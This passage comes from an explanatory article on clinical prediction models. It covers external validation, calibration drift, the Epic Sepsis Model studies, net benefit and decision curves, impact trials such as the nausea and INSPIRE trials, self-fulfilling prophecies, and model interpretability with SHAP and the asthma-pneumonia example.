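Hospitals also measure things differently. One item in the Wells score for blood clots in the lung asks whether a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. Doctors' agreement on this item was only 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, a deep-learning model detected hip fractures on X-rays with a C statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched for age, symptoms, scanner type, X-ray priority and other factors, the C statistic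 fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's accuracy had evidently come from clues that would be useless in a hospital with a single scanner. Measuring more carefully can also make predictions worse if the model was developed on less carefully measured data.

Models can also become less accurate as treatment and patients change over time. Researchers built several models of kidney injury from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The C statistic stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the injury became rarer. The heart surgery model EuroSCORE also increasingly overestimated risk. At the start of the period studied, its average predicted mortality was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths roughly halved,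 from 0.73 to 0.37. The C statistic showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

Studies can measure the same outcome differently. In 27 studies of delirium prediction models, staff used at least ten methods to detect delirium, some once a day and some more often, so its recorded frequency varied widely. A model calibrated to one method will be wrong for another, even if the patients are identical.

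Some of these differences exist within a single hospital. According to *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables tested had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Different numbers of patients may explain some of this gap. Blood lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments.

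### How often do researchers check?

Recent reviews suggest that clinicians will rarely find several good validations of the model they want to use. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* identified seven models for infections related to peritoneal dialysis. One had been externally validated by the reviewers' strict definition, and three by a looser one. None had complete calibration results. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, which covers heart damage from cancer immunotherapy, found only seven externally validated models, most of them tested in small samples.

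Researchers often cannot validate existing models. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* pooled data from many studies of pregnancy but could test only 24 of 131 published models. Some articles did not describe the model well enough, and some models needed predictors that the data lacked. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, which concerns a lung disease of premature babies, could test 6 of 53 models in the study's own patients. A clinician whose hospital does not record a model's predictors could not use that model either.

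### What can a clinician reasonably ask for?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so one external validation is only a snapshot. Good performance in dozens of varied places with recent data would be very reassuring, they write, but would not guarantee good performance in the next hospital or in future patients. They also say there is no scientific basis for declaring a model valid because its C statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8.

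They recommend that researchers build fewer new models and test promising ones in many places, reporting how much the results vary. They also question journals that require an external validation in every article about a new model, because developers may then report one favourable result and leave out others.

Clinicians can ask to see a model's results from several places, including some that resemble their own, with the worst results as well as the average. They can also ask for a calibration plot based on recent patients and enough outcomes. If the model is going into their hospital's record system, they can ask whether the hospital has tested it on its own patients and who will repeat the test. Few clinicians could run such a test themselves, but a hospital with thousands of admissions can.

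If a model performs poorly in a hospital's own patients, the hospital may be able to update it instead of replacing it. *Developing clinical prediction models* lists three ways to do this: recalibrating the model, re-estimating some of its weights or adding predictors. Machine-learning models can be recalibrated too. When a random forest that predicted recovery from stroke performed poorly in new data, researchers recalibrated it by fitting a logistic regression to its predictions.

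### The Epic Sepsis Model

The most closely studied example of these problems is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The model was built by Epic Systems, whose record system was used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The first version was a logistic regression. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score triggers an alert.

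An early study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado. One author worked for Epic. The model's C statistic was 0.73, better than the 0.62 for the early warning score that the hospitals already used. But patients reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first taken blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Many alerts may therefore have come too late to give staff new information.

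In 2021, a University of Michigan team externally validated Epic's sepsis prediction model and found a C statistic of only 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information for customers. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the number would have been 109 if staff had reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis within the next four hours. The model caught 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all those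 with sepsis.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to US health agencies' own. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

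Epic replied that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. A low threshold has that effect with any alert, but it cannot explain the low C statistic, which does not depend on a threshold. Michigan's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Epic pointed to lower sepsis mortality at a South Carolina health system as well, which is a claim about the model's benefit rather than its accuracy.

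Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing of predictions matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and changed only which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | C statistic | Sensitivity | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
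| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A figure of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The first version used clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics, as predictors, so it could do well by detecting that doctors had already recognised sepsis.

The Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 15% of sepsis cases within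 six hours of an alert, and half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression, and it adopts a newer international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Hospitals can also have it retrained on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

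Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Wong was also the first author of the 2021 study. The new version did better than the old one everywhere, and its C statistics were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. But the results varied considerably between the four systems:

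| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| C statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest C statistic but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was so rare there. The last row matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Michigan's C statistic therefore excludes nearly a third of its cases.

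The first version's C statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. The best-known figure for that version, 0.63 from 2021, also came from a single hospital using one definition of sepsis, and would have been a poor estimate of the model's accuracy at some other hospitals.

All four systems were already using the new version when Wong and colleagues collected their data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could have caused a patient to be counted as having sepsis and made the prediction appear correct. The recorded frequency of sepsis did not change after the systems adopted the new version, which makes a large effect less likely.

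Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running a retrained second version silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. In the same 198,494 encounters, the C statistic was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. More than twice as many cases met Sepsis-3 as met the quality-reporting definition. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case.

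Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without retraining, also silently, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They first judged the model by one score per patient, as most studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. The C statistic was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one.

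Then they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The C statistic fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes the model look more accurate than it is, partly because it ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis set off earlier in their stay. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, but when the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the C statistic dropped to 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later true one. Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found a C statistic of 0.84, but they used a retrained model and a different method, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much retraining helps.

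### Accuracy in smaller groups

A model can perform well on average across a hospital but poorly for a particular clinician's patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the C statistic was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. About a third of the older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert, compared with 9% of those aged 34 to 69. The model would therefore be much less useful to a geriatrician than its overall performance suggests.

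An overall C statistic can overstate how well a model identifies sepsis in patients on the wards. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the C statistic was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were presumably easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, which raises the overall figure.

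Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues found no large differences by race or sex beyond those explained by the frequency of sepsis. Byrd (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, found that the performance of another commercial model, which predicts deterioration in hospital, differed between demographic groups. The sepsis results could also hide a difference between groups, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked cases are counted as healthy patients, and the model is scored as correct when it misses them too.

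Each group also needs enough cases. Tuttle and colleagues had 1,049 cases of sepsis, but only 77 were in Black patients and 54 in patients under 34, fewer than the 100 that the rule of thumb requires. In Dutta and colleagues' study, just one of 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics had sepsis. The C statistic was 0.80 under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 under the public health definition, and neither is useful for judging how the model would perform on a maternity ward.

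## Does using an accurate model improve care?

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if it leads someone to act differently and the new action works better. *Prognosis and prognostic research* (Moons, Altman and colleagues, 2009) therefore distinguishes validation studies, which need no control group, from impact studies, which compare doctors who use the model with doctors who do not. Impact studies measure the doctors' decisions, their patients' health or the cost of care. Arshi and colleagues' follow-up showed that such studies are rare.

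Clinicians also care about what a prediction is for. The Brisbane nurses wanted advice more than a probability. A nurse who is given a risk of 12% still has to decide whether to call a doctor.

### From a risk to a decision

To act on a predicted risk, a clinician needs a decision threshold, the lowest risk at which she would treat the patient or order a further test. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses prostate biopsy as an example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing a high-grade cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Other doctors, and the patients themselves, may reasonably choose different thresholds. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk, while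 an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug to prevent heart attacks causes, in 1% of patients, a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, its benefit equals its harm for a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, because it lowers that risk by 1 percentage point. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

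Net benefit uses the threshold to weigh the patients a model correctly identifies against the false alarms:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients and pt is the threshold. True positives are patients above the threshold who have the event, and false positives are patients above it who do not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have the event and the threshold is 10%, so that each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive. A model flags 300 patients, of whom 80 have the event:

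| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients the model flags | 80 | 220 | 0.080 − 0.220/9 = 0.056 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.056 is equivalent to finding 56 events per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. Compared with treating everyone, the model misses 20 events but spares 680 patients unnecessary treatment. If one missed event counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, the 20 misses offset 180 of the 680, leaving the equivalent of 500 avoided treatments.

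Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0 here only because the threshold equals the frequency of the event. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit would be 0.053, and a model would have to beat that to be worth using. Researchers therefore often plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, called a decision curve.

Unlike the C statistic, net benefit also depends on calibration. If a programming error divided every prediction by ten, the C statistic would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would appear to have a 4% risk and would probably not get a biopsy. A model can therefore have a higher C statistic than another model but a lower net benefit.

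The net benefit calculation assumes that clinicians follow the threshold and that the flagged patients should be treated. It also usually compares the model with treating everyone or no one, whereas most doctors already choose whom to treat. A good net benefit is a reason to test a model in practice but cannot replace that test.

### The nausea trial

Many patients feel sick or vomit after a general anaesthetic. Preventive drugs help, and guidelines recommend giving more of them to patients at higher risk, so a model that predicts this risk could improve care. Researchers at a university hospital in Utrecht tested one in a large randomised trial, *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (Kappen, Moons and colleagues, 2014).

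The model had seven predictors: age, sex, smoking, type of surgery, type of anaesthetic, whether the patient would go home the same day, and any history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery. Researchers had validated it externally and then updated it for Utrecht, where its C statistic was a modest 0.68.

The trial randomised 79 anaesthesiologists instead of their patients. A doctor who saw predictions for only some patients might learn from them and treat the others differently too, which would hide the model's effect. Doctors in the intervention group had the patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation. They also attended teaching sessions about the model and the drugs, but the software did not recommend treatment. The other doctors worked as usual.

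The researchers enrolled 12,032 adults having planned surgery in 2006 and 2007. After excluding doctors who had treated fewer than 50 of these patients, they analysed 57 doctors and 11,613 patients. Doctors who saw the predictions gave about twice as much preventive treatment as the others, and matched it more closely to the patient's risk. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting or needed a drug for it within 24 hours, compared with 43% in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10), which is compatible with a fall of roughly three percentage points at most, while the researchers had planned for a fall of ten.

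The researchers suggested several explanations. The model may not have been accurate enough to improve on the doctors' own judgement, and doctors in the control group were already giving more drugs to patients at higher risk. Doctors who saw the predictions mostly stopped at two preventive treatments, even for high-risk patients who may have needed more. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in earlier trials, which often enrolled patients at particularly high risk. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations.

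The doctors gave further reasons when Kappen, van Loon and colleagues interviewed eight of them and surveyed all 57 for *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (2016). The predictions had made them more aware of nausea, but they did not consider it one of the most important outcomes, and they usually decided about preventive drugs by intuition. They also pointed out that the model did not weigh the drugs' benefits and risks. A doctor might know, for example, that a patient was prone to an irregular heartbeat, which some of the drugs can cause. Combining this information with the predicted percentage took effort during an operation, and the doctors thought a recommendation would help.

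Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, studied 1,483 inpatients before and after a hospital introduced the predicted risk of nausea together with a recommended treatment. Doctors gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs. The odds of nausea fell by 40% overall and by 55% in high-risk patients.

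Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, conclude from the two studies that giving doctors a recommendation has more effect than giving them a predicted risk alone. This is plausible, but the second study was not randomised, so other changes over time could have contributed to its result. Of its 42 senior doctors, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have encouraged them to prescribe more. The second study also did not test whether the hospital could have achieved the same reduction without a model, by giving everyone more drugs.

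### Recent trials

The clearest recent benefit comes from a model tied to a single decision. Doctors often give patients with an infection an extended-spectrum antibiotic in case the bacteria are resistant to standard ones, although most of these patients do not need it. In the four INSPIRE trials, software estimated the risk of a resistant infection from the patient's record. *Improving empiric antibiotic selection for patients with cancer* explains that when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, a prompt appeared only if the risk was below 10%, and it recommended a standard antibiotic instead.

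The trials randomised whole hospitals. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) included 59 hospitals, and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) included 92. According to CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, the prompts reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days by 28% for pneumonia, 17% for urinary infections, 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections. The comparison hospitals had ordinary programmes to limit antibiotic use, so these reductions were beyond what such programmes achieve. The figures measure prescribing, not patients' health. The trials also did not compare the prompts with a simple reminder to use standard antibiotics, so they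 cannot show how much of the effect came from the predictions.

Two other trials reported fewer deaths. The CONCERN trial tested a machine-learning model that uses nurses' notes and records to warn that a patient may be deteriorating. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the model, compared with 0.95% in units without it. That is one fewer death per 250 patients. The second trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software warned physicians when it estimated from a patient's heart tracing that the risk of death was high, and mortality was lower with the warnings.

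A review of similar systems found no clear benefit. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, identified 28 randomised trials of ways to detect deterioration outside intensive care. Compared with standard care, alerts or displays based on prediction models had an odds ratio of 1.22 for death (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31) and 0.95 for emergency transfer to intensive care (95% interval 0.58 to 1.52). The models might therefore prevent many deaths, have no effect or do harm, and Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in these estimates as very low.

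CONCERN is compatible with this result. Yin and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it included intensive care units and had no separate results for the other wards. They also note that, in a corrected analysis, the model shortened hospital stays by only about 4%. In CONCERN, patients in units that used the model had a lower risk of death but more unexpected transfers to intensive care. A transfer can mean that a patient got worse or that staff noticed the problem in time, so the number of transfers is a poor measure of whether a model helps.

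One trial in the main analysis, CoMET, displayed predicted risks for some beds but not others. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with the display, which made the two groups hard to compare. When Yin and colleagues pooled CoMET with another trial, they found no clear effect on length of stay.

Yin and colleagues suggest that an accurate model may fail to help because staff do not change their decisions, nobody is responsible for responding, or the alert arrives after clinicians have already recognised the problem. Many of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in Colorado may have come too late in this way. Differences in staffing and training could explain why similar models do well in one hospital and badly in another, but researchers often leave these details out. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, a systematic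 review of 19 studies, found that only 12 reported which professionals were meant to use the system and nine described any training.

Researchers could not run a trial of every published model. Moons and colleagues think that a model with nearly perfect predictions in several validations may not need one. They give the example of a model for diagnosing the type of acute meningitis, which had a C statistic of 0.98 in two validations. Few models predict this well. For the rest, Moons and colleagues, like Kappen and colleagues, suggest estimating before any trial how the predictions would change treatment and what the treatment would achieve. If the estimate shows no likely benefit, researchers can skip the trial.

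### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also do harm while its predictions appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

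Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group but makes no difference in the second. The hospital used to treat everyone, so its model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. The hospital now withholds radiotherapy from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

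| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| C statistic | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Net benefit of withholding treatment | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the C statistic rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. Net benefit triples because a true positive is defined as a patient who goes untreated and dies. The formula therefore counts the 20 extra deaths as successes and cannot show that lack of treatment caused them.

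A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of these patients survive. But the hospital might respond by recalibrating the model to predict 20%. That prediction would be correct under the new policy, and would make radiotherapy for these patients look even more futile.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Good calibration after deployment is therefore no evidence that a model has improved treatment. If anything, it suggests the opposite.

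Conversely, a helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose a hospital starts treating patients at high risk of a heart attack, whom it previously left untreated, and the treatment works. These patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the model distinguishes them less well and its C statistic falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of that fall would lose this benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for poor results such as that of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, although the definition of sepsis accounts for much of that model's shortfall.

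The proofs cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no predictor, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and doctors who always follow the threshold. Real doctors do not always follow it, as the nausea trial showed. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this kind of harm could occur without unusually large treatment effects, but they did not show that any model in use has caused it. The conditions for it do exist, for instance in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid burdening patients with treatment when the outlook is poor. Whether this is right depends on how much those patients would gain from treatment, which doctors cannot tell from a prediction of survival.

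Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial to find out whether a model does more good than harm. The trial would give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Hospitals that cannot do this can compare outcomes before and after they introduce the model, including in the groups whose treatment changed, but other changes in care over the same period may also affect the outcomes.

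## How much of a model's working must a clinician understand?

A trial can show that a model improves care even if nobody understands how the model works. Wyatt and Altman nevertheless wanted doctors to be able to see how a model is built, and many clinicians say that they want to follow its reasoning, although few ask for the algorithm. Whether they need to depends on what there is to understand. Writers on the subject use the word "transparency" for four different things:

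- Inputs: the clinician knows which predictors the model uses and how its developers defined them. She can then enter the right values and notice when the model leaves out something important about her patient.
- Formula: anyone can see the complete calculation. Researchers need it to test the model elsewhere, and a clinician can retrace a prediction if the calculation is short enough.
- Explanation: the software shows what raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk.
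- Development and testing: the clinician can find out whose data the developers used, which outcome the model predicts and how accurate it was in other places.

A model can be transparent in one of these ways but not in the others. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A formula with two predictors is a black box under this definition if a company refuses to publish the weights, and so is a neural network with millions of published weights, because no doctor could follow its calculation. Developers can publish the inputs and test results of any model, however complicated, so the dispute over black boxes is mainly about the formula and the explanation.

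### A points score, an additive model and a black box

The invented heart-attack model from earlier has log-odds of −5 + 0.04 × age, plus 0.7 for diabetes. Developers could turn it into a points score that gives one point for each full decade over 40 and two points for diabetes. A 40-year-old without diabetes has zero points and log-odds of −3.4, and each point adds 0.4. A 70-year-old with diabetes has five points and a risk of 20%, close to the formula's 18%. A doctor can add up the points in her head, but the rounding makes the score somewhat less accurate. A 79-year-old with diabetes also has five points, although the formula gives that patient a risk of 24%.

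A generalised additive model is still a sum, but it replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

log-odds = intercept + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

The software fits each curve to the data, and a reader can look up a patient's values on the graphs and add the results. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model for deaths from pneumonia. Its curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old has nearly twice the odds of dying that a 45-year-old has, other things being equal. The model also has ten terms for pairs of predictors, such as age and cancer, which the researchers display as heat maps.

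A random forest or a neural network has no such graphs. Its developers can add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. One of the most widely used methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the predictors, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In principle, the calculation starts from the average prediction, fills in the patient's values one at a time and records how much each value changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

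In a formula that only adds things up, the order makes no difference, so the heart-attack model gives a simple example. Suppose that the patients used for comparison have a mean age of 60 and that 20% of them have diabetes. For a 70-year-old with diabetes, the SHAP values are:

| | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the comparison patients | −5 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.7 × 0.2 | −2.46 |
| Contribution of age | 0.04 × (70 − 60) | +0.40 |
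| Contribution of diabetes | 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) | +0.56 |
| This patient | | −1.50 |

Log-odds of −1.50 correspond to an 18% risk, the same as the formula gives. Diabetes contributes 0.56 rather than 0.7 because the average already includes the 20% of patients who have it. If 60% of the comparison patients had diabetes, this patient's risk would still be 18%, but diabetes would contribute only 0.28. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret unless the doctor knows which patients it uses for comparison.

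SHAP values for a black-box model can also hide how predictors work together. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of patients who have both a fever and low blood pressure, and adds nothing for either sign alone. Half of all patients have each sign, and the two signs occur independently. The average addition is 0.25, so a patient with both signs is 0.75 above average, and SHAP assigns 0.375 to each sign. An additive model that gave each sign a weight of 0.75 would produce the same two values. A doctor who saw only this patient's SHAP values could not tell which model produced them, although the two models give different predictions for a patient who has only a fever.

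SHAP values describe the model, not the causes of disease. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* (2026), a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, stresses that a predictor with a high SHAP value influences the model but does not necessarily cause the outcome. The SHAP value of 0.56 for diabetes does not mean that curing the patient's diabetes would lower the log-odds by 0.56. The weight of 0.7 in the original formula does not show the effect of a cure either, so a clinician can make the same mistake with a readable formula.

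LIME, another post hoc method, fits a simple model to the black box's predictions for slightly altered versions of the patient's data. Its results can depend on how the software alters the data. Saliency maps, which are also post hoc, highlight the areas of an X-ray or other image that most influenced the prediction.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues recount. The researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with a C statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

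The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on intensive care. As in the earlier radiotherapy example, the recorded outcomes depended on treatment that the model did not take into account.

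The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the predictors, but decided against the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, in which case a network could have recommended sending them home. They used logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a protective weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

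Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 predictors. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The graphs also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered zero for every rate considered normal.

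The case shows that reading a model can reveal dangerous patterns, but it is weaker evidence that such patterns can't be found in a black box. Caruana and colleagues do not report that anyone checked how the neural networks treated asthma. The researchers could have given a network the same patient with and without asthma and compared the predictions. Doing this for all 46 predictors would not have taken long, although it could have missed patterns that depend on combinations of predictors. Readable models also did not prevent the original researchers from overlooking the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. Someone still has to examine every term and know enough medicine to recognize the strange ones.

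Correcting the model is also harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But developers cannot tell from the data how far to raise it, because most patients with asthma had received intensive treatment. If they remove asthma and refit the model, it may attribute part of asthma's effect to related predictors such as wheezing.

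The model was right in one sense, since patients with asthma did die less often under usual care. But *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk before any treatment. A doctor who knew that the developers had used data from treated patients could recognise this mismatch without seeing the formula. But she would probably not have thought of asthma in particular unless someone had seen the asthma pattern in a model.

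### Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. Her argument is easier to accept if interpretable models are just as accurate, and she calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful predictors such as age and blood pressure. Once developers have prepared such data well, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple methods. Readable results also help developers find errors in the data. In her own project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and correcting the data made more difference than changing the algorithm.

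Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on two clinical datasets. Besides the pneumonia data, they used hospital records with 3,956 predictors to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. They built those models on 195,901 patients and tested them on 100,823 from the following year. The C statistics were:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
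|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of predictors | 0.858 | 0.783 |
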